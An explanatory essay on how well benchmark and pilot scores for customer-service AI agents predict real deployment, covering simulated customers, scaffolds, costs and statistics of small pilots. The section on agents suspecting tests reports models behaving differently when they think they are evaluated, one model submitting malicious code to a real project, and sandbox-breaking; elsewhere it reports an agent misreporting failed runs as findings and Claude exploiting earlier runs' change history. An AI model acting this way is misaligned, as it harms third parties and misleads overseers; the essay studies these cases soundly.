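Four of the 31 simulators were models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or write more like people. The agent scored lower with these than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' difficulty following the role's instructions, not to greater realism. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

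Participants also judged whether the agent had completed their task, and said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. Some of those failures presumably came from the faulty answer keys. In others, the customer may not have noticed a mistake, such as a refund to the wrong card, which they wouldn't see until the statement arrived. Evaluations that use real people instead of a simulator therefore still need a good grader.

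### Differences between groups of speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether agents serve all customers equally well. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups had about 40 people. Each participant attempted four of 18 retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o.

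| Group | Age 18–34 | Age 35–54 | Age 55+ | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| India | 46.2% | | | |
| Kenya | 43.5% | | | |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | | | |

The 11-point gap between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among the oldest participants, although only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over. The differences between countries were not significant.

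The cause of the American gap is less certain. The agent took the right action with a wrong detail in 39% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25% for the other group. But the two groups' messages were almost equally long and equally polite, and because dialect and race coincided in this sample, the study can't separate their effects. An evaluation with one standard simulated customer would not have revealed the gap.

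The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the Americans and 50% of the time with GPT-4o as the customer, but the 50% is a result of how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. They ran every retail task five times with the simulator and picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. Comparing results at each level of difficulty is therefore more informative. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

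Luck probably explains part of the first difference. A task with a 20% chance of success fails five times in a row about a third of the time. If the tasks' chances of success were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, those with no successes in five runs would succeed about 14% of the time in new runs with the same simulator. By the same calculation, tasks with three successes would fall only from 60% to 57%, so luck accounts for little of the drop to 39.0%. But each level has only three tasks, so one odd task could change either figure a lot.

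### Should an agent cope with a bad simulator?

Yao and colleagues accept that their simulated customers are imperfect, but argue that real customers are varied and imperfect too, so a good agent should be able to cope with both. Critics answer that simulators and people make different kinds of mistakes.

Seshadri and colleagues provide evidence for both positions. They read 45 failed conversations with the simulator and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible for each failure.

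| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customer | Human customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 22 | 11 |
| Customer | 18 | 28 |
| Both | 1 | 5 |
| Other | 4 | 1 |

Human customers caused more of the failures than simulated ones did, so Yao and colleagues are right that a test with faultless customers would be unrealistic. But a developer who reads only the failures with simulated customers will mostly find the agent's own errors, and may miss the misunderstandings that cause most failures with human customers.

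An agent can recover from only some of a simulated customer's mistakes. If the customer is vague, the agent can ask another question. If she confirms a change and immediately ends the run, nothing the agent does afterwards counts. If a real customer said yes and closed the chat, the shop's agent could still change her order. The argument that agents should be robust therefore applies only to mistakes an agent could recover from, such as those of vague, impatient or forgetful customers.

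One response is to make simulated customers difficult on purpose. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) defines four types of uncooperative behaviour, adds them to τ-bench and another dialogue test, and reports that leading agents did significantly worse. This helps find weaknesses, but the score is no closer to a success rate with real customers unless the simulated customers are difficult in the same ways and as often as real ones.

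The human studies are also an imperfect standard because their participants were acting from a script. A real passenger who wants to fly on Friday already knows the day, while a participant has to remember it from written instructions. Some of the 28 failures that human customers caused presumably came from misreading those instructions, a mistake that would be much rarer among people with their own requests. Agents may therefore do better with real customers than with these participants.

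I think the experiments settle the narrower question.

An agent's success rate with simulated customers is not an estimate of its success rate with people, and simulators and people cause failures in different proportions. The experiments don't show whether agents would rank differently with people, because each of the two studies tested people with only one agent. Both agents are well behind the best available now, so the difference between the two success rates is unknown for a current agent.

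### Changing the simulator changes the score

An agent's score depends partly on which model simulates the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran the same GPT-4o agent three times on all 115 retail tasks with each of four models as the customer. The agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It may have scored higher with the newer simulators because they are more capable or because they saw the tasks in training, but the researchers couldn't tell which.

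OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives retail scores for three agents, each with two different simulators.

| Agent's model | GPT-4o as customer | GPT-4.1 as customer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0% | 73.6% | +5.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.8% | 65.4% | +9.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 22.6% | 23.5% | +0.9 points |

OpenAI considers the higher scores the agents' "true performance" because GPT-4.1 follows the instructions for playing the customer better and so spoils fewer runs. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure what an agent can do for a customer who makes no mistakes, but it is much less convincing as a claim about real customers, since most of the simulators Zhou and colleagues tested were already easier to serve than people.

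More capable models don't always simulate customers more realistically. Zhou and colleagues scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people, combining its behaviour, its ratings of the agent and the agent's success rates. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the much smaller GPT-4o mini scored 72.1. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when separate groups of people were compared with each other.

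Changing a simulator's prompt does not easily fix it either. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

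When Seshadri and colleagues added an instruction to use polite phrases sparingly, 11 of their 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. This is weak evidence for their inference that results are sensitive to the prompt. Even with the same prompt, a task with a 50% chance of success gets a different number of successes in a second set of five runs about three times in four. With the added instruction, the agent succeeded in only three fewer of the 90 runs.

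Comparing agents across simulators can reverse their ranking, as OpenAI's figures show. With GPT-4o as the customer, a GPT-4o agent scored 60.3% on the retail tasks, 4.5 points above GPT-4.1 mini. Comparing that 60.3% with the 65.4% that GPT-4.1 mini scored with the other simulator would wrongly put GPT-4.1 mini five points ahead. Subtracting a fixed correction wouldn't help, because the change of simulator moved GPT-4.1 mini's score by almost ten points and another agent's by less than one. The only sound way to compare two such agents is therefore to run both with the same simulated customer.

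## From a pilot score to performance in deployment

Imagine that the airline has corrected its answer keys, recruited people to play the customers and run enough tasks for a narrow confidence interval. The new pilot gives a success rate of 82%. Management will probably treat this as a forecast for next year's passengers, but the forecast rests on six premises that the pilot doesn't test:

1. The airline deploys the same system that it tested.
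2. Passengers bring the same mix of requests.
3. The live tools and data behave like those in the test.
4. The agent behaves the same way outside a test.
5. Nothing important changes after the pilot.
6. A success in the pilot is a result the airline values.

The premises needn't hold exactly, and two errors may cancel out. But the confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, so it doesn't widen no matter how badly a premise fails.

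### The same model in another scaffold

A pilot report usually names the model, but the airline will deploy the model with a scaffold and settings. Before launch, the security team may replace a tool, or someone may lower the reasoning setting to save money. Kapoor and colleagues tested several models on GAIA's 165 public questions in two scaffolds, their own "generalist" scaffold and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research. The figures below come from their paper and the *GAIA Benchmark* leaderboard.

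| Model and reasoning setting | Generalist | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 56.4% | 37.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| Claude Opus 4, no reasoning | 30.3% | 57.6% |
| o4-mini, low | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| o4-mini, high | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

Each score comes from a single run, so some of these gaps could be noise. In the generalist scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 93 questions correctly without reasoning and 106 with reasoning set to high. Both runs used the same questions. With separate samples, the gap of 7.9 points would be only 1.5 standard errors, but with shared questions it is significant by McNemar's test if no more than 37 were answered correctly in only one run. Judging by Mustahsan and colleagues' repeated runs, two runs of the same GPT-5 agent would differ in this way on about 22 questions, and runs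 at two different settings would presumably differ on more. The gain may well be real, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish it. Anyone can download the records of both runs from the leaderboard and count the differences.

The gap between scaffolds is too large to be sampling error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 32 fewer questions correctly in Open Deep Research than in the generalist scaffold without reasoning, and 47 fewer at the high reasoning setting. These gaps are 3.6 and 5.4 standard errors, even without pairing the results by question. The generalist scaffold isn't better for every model, since Claude Opus 4 scored 27 points lower in it and GPT-4.1 scored about the same in both. A single run can't show whether a scaffold suits a model badly or a technical failure lowered its score. Kapoor and colleagues warn that an agent may hit a provider's rate limit and fail without an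 error message, which the benchmark then counts as a wrong answer.

More reasoning didn't reliably help either. In Open Deep Research, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got two fewer answers right at the high setting. Across 36 comparisons on nine benchmarks, higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. The paper's abstract describes this as reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the 21 include ties. If the setting made no difference, slightly more than half of the comparisons would be equal or lower, so 21 of 36 is about what chance would produce. This result is a good reason not to assume that more reasoning helps, but it is weak evidence that more reasoning hurts.

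A "high" reasoning setting can mean different things for different providers. The software library in these tests gave Anthropic's models 4,096 tokens of reasoning at that level, while OpenAI doesn't publish what its levels mean. An airline that changes providers after the pilot may therefore change how much the agent reasons, even if it keeps the setting at "high".

### When passengers bring harder requests

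Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of simple requests, such as cancelling one ticket, and on 50% of compound ones, such as moving a flight, adding a bag and reclaiming a seat fee. In the pilot, 80% of the requests were simple:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

In use, only 40% are simple:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%

The failure rate almost doubles, from 18% to 34%, although the agent is as good as before. Such a shift is plausible if passengers can already make simple changes on the airline's website, because those who contact the agent will then mostly have problems the website couldn't solve.

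Let w be the share of each type of request in the pilot and p the agent's success rate on it, and let w′ and p′ be the same quantities in deployment. The change in the overall success rate is then

Σ (w′ − w) p + Σ w′ (p′ − p)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix, here minus 16 points. An airline with records of real requests can calculate it in advance. The second sum is the effect of the agent doing better or worse on the same type of request, which reweighting can't predict. If the live systems lowered the success rate on compound requests from 50% to 40%, the second sum would be minus 6 points and the overall rate would fall to 60%.

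Reweighting also shows how imprecisely the pilot measured success on compound requests. In a 20-task pilot with this mix, only four tasks would be compound. If the agent passed two of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate on compound requests would run from 15% to 85%. Those requests make up 60% of the real work, so the forecast success rate in deployment could be from 45% to 87%, even if the 90% for simple requests were exactly right.

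A pilot may contain nothing like the hardest real requests. SaaS-Bench, the test of business software in which an agent created a customer record for the wrong person, has 106 tasks, 99 of which involve at least two applications. Shi and colleagues found that one model took more than 100 steps on nearly all the text-only tasks, whereas the original τ-bench allows 30 actions. Claude Opus 4.7, the model with the best partial score, earned 43.9% of the points but fully completed only four tasks (3.8%). Newer models have since appeared, so these rates are probably out of date. But a pilot made up of short tasks in a single application still can't show how an agent copes with long tasks across several.

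### Live tools and live data

In a live reservation system, a cancellation request might time out after the system has already cancelled the ticket. An agent that retries the request could trigger a second refund. The original τ-bench doesn't test this, because its tools always make clear whether a change went through.

Some of a pilot's failures may come from faults in the test environment, so an agent could do better in a well-maintained live system. On three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed runs. On AssistantBench, 56% of failed runs had such an obstacle, compared with 2% of successful ones. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agents would have succeeded without the obstacles, since another error might have followed.

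The agent could also have more limited tools in deployment than in the pilot. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams whose agents served real users. In five cases, connecting the agent to older systems with their own security and compliance requirements had limited what it could do or where the team could use it. If the airline's pilot agent could issue refunds directly, but the live one has to file a request with the finance department, the pilot's refund results measure how well the agent used a tool it no longer has.

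Most models handled the simulated faults in the reliability study well, but Rabanser and colleagues caution that these faults are only some of the shifts agents encounter in practice.

### When the agent suspects a test

Recent models often mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment test. Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI as also finding more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

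Alignment tests often give a model an opportunity to misbehave, which may itself make the model suspect a test. The rates at which models recognize these tests therefore don't apply to a τ-bench rebooking task or a GAIA question. An agent may still recognize those as tests, since both benchmarks are public and GAIA's formatting instructions are distinctive.

An agent that suspects it is being tested could change what it chooses to do, such as whether it asks for a "yes" before cancelling a ticket or checks a refund a second time. Suspicion can't give it an ability it lacks, such as working out a fare difference, so it is more likely to distort measures of rule-following than measures of skill. The agent might be more careful because it expects a grader, or less careful because it assumes that no real money is involved.

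During a test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but this made no measurable difference to the attack rate. That result covers one model in one unusual scenario. For ordinary tool tasks, the size of the effect is unknown, and a pilot can't measure it because every run in a pilot is a test.

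### Changes after the pilot

The airline's agent can change even if the airline doesn't change its own software. Kapoor and colleagues found that the provider Together AI had switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version of the model, under the same name, on the day that version came out. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to several providers, could by default send one request to a copy of a model stored in 4-bit numbers and the next to a copy stored in 8-bit numbers. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it removed an option that many scaffolds used, so those scaffolds didn't work with the new models until developers changed the code.

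An upgrade to a better model can also make an agent worse. Pan and colleagues describe teams that had tuned their scaffolds and prompts so closely to one model that switching to a newer one broke the workflow. One team kept its old models running alongside the new ones for this reason. An airline whose agent scored 82% can't assume that every later version will score at least as high.

Gradual decline is much harder to notice than a sudden breakdown when nobody learns promptly whether the agent was right. In one of Pan and colleagues' cases, an agent helped clinicians obtain insurance approval for treatments, and the team learned about mistakes only through financial losses or delays for patients. A wrong refund could similarly go unnoticed until the accounts department finds it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations over time because databases, data formats and tools all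 change after the first one. Repeating the old tasks can reveal a change in the agent, but not in what passengers ask for.

### What a failure costs

A success rate counts an expensive failure the same as a harmless one. Kapoor and colleagues list mistakes from their τ-bench airline runs that would have been expensive in a real company:

- One agent refunded $200 for a delay when the rules allowed $100.
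- Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method, although the customer had a budget of $1,000.
- A third booked business class when the customer wanted the cheapest economy flight.

These runs used the "few-shot" scaffold, whose prompt contained examples from the test, so their success rates are invalid. The mistakes are still informative because they happened even with that help.

The next table compares two hypothetical agents over 100 requests. Handing a passenger over to a human costs the airline $5, and a wrong refund costs $300.

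| | Cautious agent | Bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70% | 90% |
| Passengers handed over | 30 | 8 |
| Wrong refunds | 0 | 2 |
| Cost of failures | $150 | $640 |

The bold agent ranks higher on any leaderboard, but its failures cost more than four times as much as the cautious agent's. The cautious agent is cheaper whenever a wrong refund costs more than $55. This comparison leaves out the value of a successful conversation, which an airline would need to include before choosing.

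Rabanser and colleagues' harm score does weight violations by severity, counting a mild one as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. Four mild violations therefore count as much as one severe one, whereas in the example above a wrong refund costs as much as 60 handovers. Their scale is useful for comparing models, but a company should replace the weights with its own costs.

The cost also depends on whether anyone checks the agent's work before it takes effect, since every failure reaches the customer when a customer-service agent acts alone. If an employee caught nine in ten of the bold agent's wrong refunds, their cost would fall from $600 to $60, so checking would be worthwhile if it cost less than $5.40 per request. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review for the wide use of coding assistants that are far from perfectly reliable.

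A catch rate of nine in ten may be optimistic. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone, and that they have to supervise the agent while it is working. An employee who sees only "$200 refund for a delayed flight" has no reason to object unless they check the policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human checks to the risk and reversibility of each action, and relaxing them as an agent proves reliable. The airline could let its agent search for flights without approval but require approval for refunds. To decide when to drop that requirement, it would have to record what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it, because the corrected results measure the agent and the employee together.

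A correct result may also have little value if nobody wants to use the agent. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) argues that an agent can pass every benchmark and still be abandoned by its intended users, but doesn't estimate how often this happens. For example, an airline's passengers might ask for a human as soon as the chat opens, and τ-bench doesn't simulate customers who do this.

### Agents at work

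In 2025, Pan and colleagues also surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in production or in a pilot with real users. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and 74% of those who answered a question about evaluation relied on human judgement. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 used no benchmark set. They compared versions on live users, asked for feedback and monitored the results.

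Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. Some allowed it only to read data, or had software check its changes in an isolated copy first. Others began with their own employees as users. Most of the respondents who had compared their agent with another solution preferred the agent, and the interviewed teams commonly judged productivity by the total time a job took. So agents can be useful well before they are reliable enough to work alone. But the researchers looked for teams with successful deployments and found some of them through their own contacts, so the study can't show how often a promising pilot leads to a successful deployment.

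The research group Epoch AI has tried agents on its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

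In that test, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that is common in pilot evaluations. It ran an experiment on other models with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data center. Epoch removes tasks that AI has learned to do, so models can fall short of the employee standard on every remaining task even while they take over more of the job. For example, Epoch had dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that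 step.

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the 20-point gap would be about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

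In the same year, one system scored above the human level on GAIA and two models passed almost every telecom run in τ²-bench. These results don't contradict the lower scores on paid work, because the tasks and standards differ. A GAIA answer has to match a few characters, while a freelance project has to satisfy someone who would otherwise pay a professional. A buyer who expected the 93% on GAIA to carry over to such projects would have been badly wrong, as would one who still relied on the 2.5% a year later.

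### Rankings travel better than failure rates

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a buyer often needs to know only which agent is better, and that a test much easier or harder than the real work could still rank agents correctly. Kapoor and colleagues ran the same models on several benchmarks, so their results can be used to check this. The GAIA scores below come from Open Deep Research, and the scores in the other two columns come from scaffolds designed for those kinds of task. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code.

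| Model | GAIA | AssistantBench | CORE-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 35.2% | 26.7% |
| o4-mini, high | 55.8% | 23.8% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 17.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.0% | 16.7% | 35.6% |
| o3 | 32.7% | 38.8% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 28.5% | 7.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.4% | 2.6% | 11.1% |

A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. Across the 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting tested on GAIA, AssistantBench and CORE-Bench Hard, the correlation between GAIA and AssistantBench, which both involve finding facts on the web, is about 0.7. The correlation between GAIA and CORE-Bench Hard is about 0.1, mainly because Claude Opus 4.1 came near the bottom on GAIA and at the top on CORE-Bench Hard. These calculations leave out DeepSeek R1, whose version differed between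 tests. Both figures are rough because there are so few models, some of them counted at two settings, but they suggest that a ranking can hold for similar work and fail completely on different work.

Models can rank in a similar order on two benchmarks but score very differently on each. GPT-4.1 ranked in the upper half on both web tests, but it failed half of GAIA's questions and more than four in five AssistantBench tasks, a rate nobody could have calculated from its GAIA result.

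Combining many benchmarks might give a steadier ranking. Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. The same two models tied for first in the October test on Epoch's own work, so the index correctly placed both near the top, which supports the defenders' argument. A month later their successors were roughly level on the index, but Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead on Epoch's work. The order also depends on the subject, since Lee reports that Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra in software engineering by 167 to 164.

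Companies' choices of model offer some weaker support. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used commercial closed models, and ten named models from Anthropic or OpenAI that were among the best at the time. The teams chose by trying models on their own tasks, but they started with the strongest models available to them, so their choices don't show how a lower-ranked model would have done.

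A public ranking on similar tasks is therefore a reasonable way to choose three or four agents to try. But the airline can't use it to predict whether the winner will fail 18% or 34% of passengers, and staffing the human support desk depends on that number.

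## Designing a pilot for the decision it must inform

To staff its support desk, the airline needs a good estimate of how many requests the agent will fail. Other decisions need much less evidence. If the flight search returns nothing for any date next year, for example, 20 tasks are plenty to find that out.

### What 20 tasks are good for

A fault that affects one task in five has a 99% chance of appearing at least once in 20 randomly chosen tasks, and one that affects one in ten has an 88% chance. Broken tools and unclear instructions are often at least this common early in development. A developer who has seen such a fault in a trajectory gains little from knowing its exact frequency.

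A low score is sometimes the fault of the test. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. A researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after these problems were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive scaffold.

A small pilot can also detect a very large improvement. Suppose a developer runs the old and new versions of an agent on the same 20 tasks and applies McNemar's test. A change that repairs half of all tasks and breaks none will give a significant result 98% of the time. If it repairs only a tenth of all tasks, the chance is 1%.

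Rejecting an agent takes less evidence than approving one. If the airline requires a 90% success rate, an agent with that rate would pass 14 or fewer of 20 tasks only about 1% of the time. The original pilot's result is therefore strong evidence that the agent isn't ready, provided the tasks were fair and no harder than real requests. But no result on 20 tasks could have shown it was ready, since even a perfect score is compatible with a success rate of 86%.

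Anthropic's advice to start with 20 to 50 tasks therefore suits a developer deciding what to fix next or whether to drop a weak agent, but not a manager deciding whether to approve a good one.

### The best of eight prompts

Suppose a developer tries eight prompts that all have a true success rate of 60%, each on its own 20 random tasks. Each score has a standard error of 11 points, so the highest of the eight will be about 75% on average, by luck. That score is calculated correctly, but it overstates the prompt's true success rate because the developer picked it for being the highest. Statisticians call this selection bias, or the winner's curse.

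Developers usually try all their prompts on the same tasks, which reduces the effect. An easy list raises all eight scores together and has no influence on which comes first. If ρ is the correlation between the scores, then for equally good prompts

average best score ≈ true rate + κ × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

Here κ is about 1.03 for four prompts, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. With eight prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the best score averages about 71%.

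Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the bias by having small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping any version that scored better. When selection used 16 items, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 others. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The tasks were classification and school mathematics, without tools. Hu and Tang expect random variation between runs to make the bias larger, which is a concern for anyone tuning an agent.

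The same thing happened with a real research agent. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer to write six new versions of an agent's prompts, then scored them from 0 to 1 on how well the agent's citations supported its answers. The best version scored 0.202 higher than the original on the 24 tasks used to choose it, but only 0.079 higher on 500 tasks about other topics. The list of memorized answers that made up nearly half of the winning prompt doesn't explain the gap, because it didn't raise scores even on the questions it answered. Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap to selection on a small sample with a noisy grader. Part of it also came from the original prompt, which happened to score 0.03 lower on the 24 tasks than on the 500.

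In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), language models try to improve an agent's scaffold. In 115 of 162 runs, the final version's test score was lower than the best score seen during the search. The paper cautions that this may be because the test tasks differed from those used in the search.

GAIA's leaderboard has a similar problem. According to its notes, the GAIA team's paper averages several runs where possible, whereas the leaderboard shows only the best run. This follows a sentence about the team's own entries, so it may not apply to anyone else's. If an agent varied as much from run to run as GPT-5 did in the study by Mustahsan and colleagues, the best of its five runs on the 301 test questions would be about 1.7 points, or five questions, above its average. The June 2026 winner beat the previous leaders by three questions. The winner's name ends in "v22", which suggests many earlier versions,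 but the leaderboard doesn't show how many of them the company submitted.

### A fresh set for the final measurement

The remedy is to measure the winner on tasks that were not used to choose it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of automated checks on clinical notes, new prompts appeared to gain five to seven points on 20 consultations but gained nothing on 47 others. The researchers had measured the old prompt on the 47 before the search began, so the final comparison took only one run of the new prompt. They used the set only once, because if they had revised the prompt after seeing the result, the 47 consultations would have become part of the search.

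A fresh set of items removes the bias but not the ordinary uncertainty. When Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions on 64 new items, the estimated gain was right on average, but a single estimate was still off by about six points.

A fresh set doesn't improve the choice itself either. If nothing else distinguishes eight prompts, it still makes sense to pick the one with the best score. Hu and Tang tried stricter rules, such as choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half, but none beat keeping the top scorer over a whole run.

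A company that retunes its agent every month may care less about how well this month's prompt performs than about how well its tuning usually works. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a method for a similar question in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. The evaluator freezes a shortlist of versions, takes a separate pool of tasks and splits it at random many times. In each split, the evaluator uses one part to apply a selection rule, which sets how much weight each version gets, and the other part to measure the result. The average result across splits estimates how well the shortlist and the selection rule together would do on new tasks. It does not cover the search that produced the shortlist.

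### Turning request records into a test

The airline's staff invented their first 20 tasks. For a larger test, they can sort records of real requests by type and draw tasks at random from each type (stratified sampling). They can then estimate the overall success rate by weighting each type's rate by its share of real requests.

Suppose again that 40% of requests are simple, with a 90% success rate, and 60% are compound, with a 50% success rate. With 100 tasks, stratifying the sample lowers the standard error only slightly, from 4.7 points to 4.3. Stratifying helps more with rare requests. If lost baggage makes up 2% of requests, a plain random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including none. The staff can instead include 15 baggage claims and still give them only 2% of the weight in the overall success rate.

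The sample should include refunds that the policy allows and refunds that it forbids. When Anthropic tested web search in its assistant, it similarly added questions the model could answer from memory, because a test made up only of questions that need a search would have rewarded a model that searches every time.

Requests with a common cause need to be used either all for tuning or all for testing. If a snowstorm produced 40 similar rebooking requests and staff used one of them to improve the prompt, the other 39 don't belong in the final test. Lumer and colleagues applied this rule to questions about the same topic.

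Each run should also start from a clean copy of the database. In internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude sometimes gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history left by earlier runs.

For a given number of runs, adding tasks usually helps more than repeating them, but the airline also wants to know whether the agent handles the same request consistently. The airline can run every task once and a random subset several more times.

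If two agents are still under consideration, both should get the same tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the paired bootstrap as well as McNemar's test. The evaluator calculates the difference between the agents' success rates on each task, draws a new list of tasks at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and averages the differences for the new list. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the averages as a confidence interval. The method also works when some tasks have several runs, because it keeps each task's runs together.

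More tasks won't help much if the airline wants to choose a model first and a scaffold later. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the ranking depends so much on the scaffold. The airline would learn more by testing the candidates in a second scaffold. If it already knows which complete systems it might deploy, it can skip the second scaffold.

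Staff then have to read the trajectories. With 20 runs, they can read them all. With hundreds, they can read every failure and a random sample of the successes, since some of those will be lucky or will break a rule. Docent, the language-model tool that Kapoor and colleagues used to search their trajectories, can look for any behaviour the evaluator describes. The airline could use it to find refunds made without a customer's "yes", but staff should also check some of the unflagged runs by hand.

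### When to stop

Adding tasks until the result looks convincing raises the chance of a false positive. If an evaluator compares two equally good agents after every 20 tasks, up to 100, and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level, they will find one about 14% of the time.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of tasks in advance. The test can still end early if the agent can no longer pass. If the airline will accept at most three serious errors in 300 tasks, the test can stop at the fourth. An agent that makes a serious error on 10% of requests will make its fourth after about 40 tasks on average.

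Other tests let the evaluator check the results at any time. One of these, PACE, which Hu and Tang describe, works like a betting game. The evaluator starts with one unit of money and bets half of the current total on the new agent each time the two agents' results differ. The total grows by half if the new agent was right and halves if it was wrong. If the agents are equally good, the average stays at one unit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. An evaluator who accepts the new agent at 20 units can therefore check after every task. Without any losses, the new agent needs eight wins to reach 20 units, compared with six to pass the usual McNemar's test. Hu and Tang warn that either test's guarantee holds only for one version chosen in advance and tested on fresh items.

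Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use early results to decide which task to run next. They aim to estimate how many tasks an agent performs dependably, for example with a success probability above 90%. For each task, they start with a probability distribution over the agent's success rate and update it after every run. If all success rates are equally likely at the start, the chance that the true rate is above 90% is 19% after one success and 47% after five successes in five runs. They choose the next task by where they expect a run to most reduce uncertainty about the number of dependable tasks, so a task the agent has already failed several times gets few further runs.

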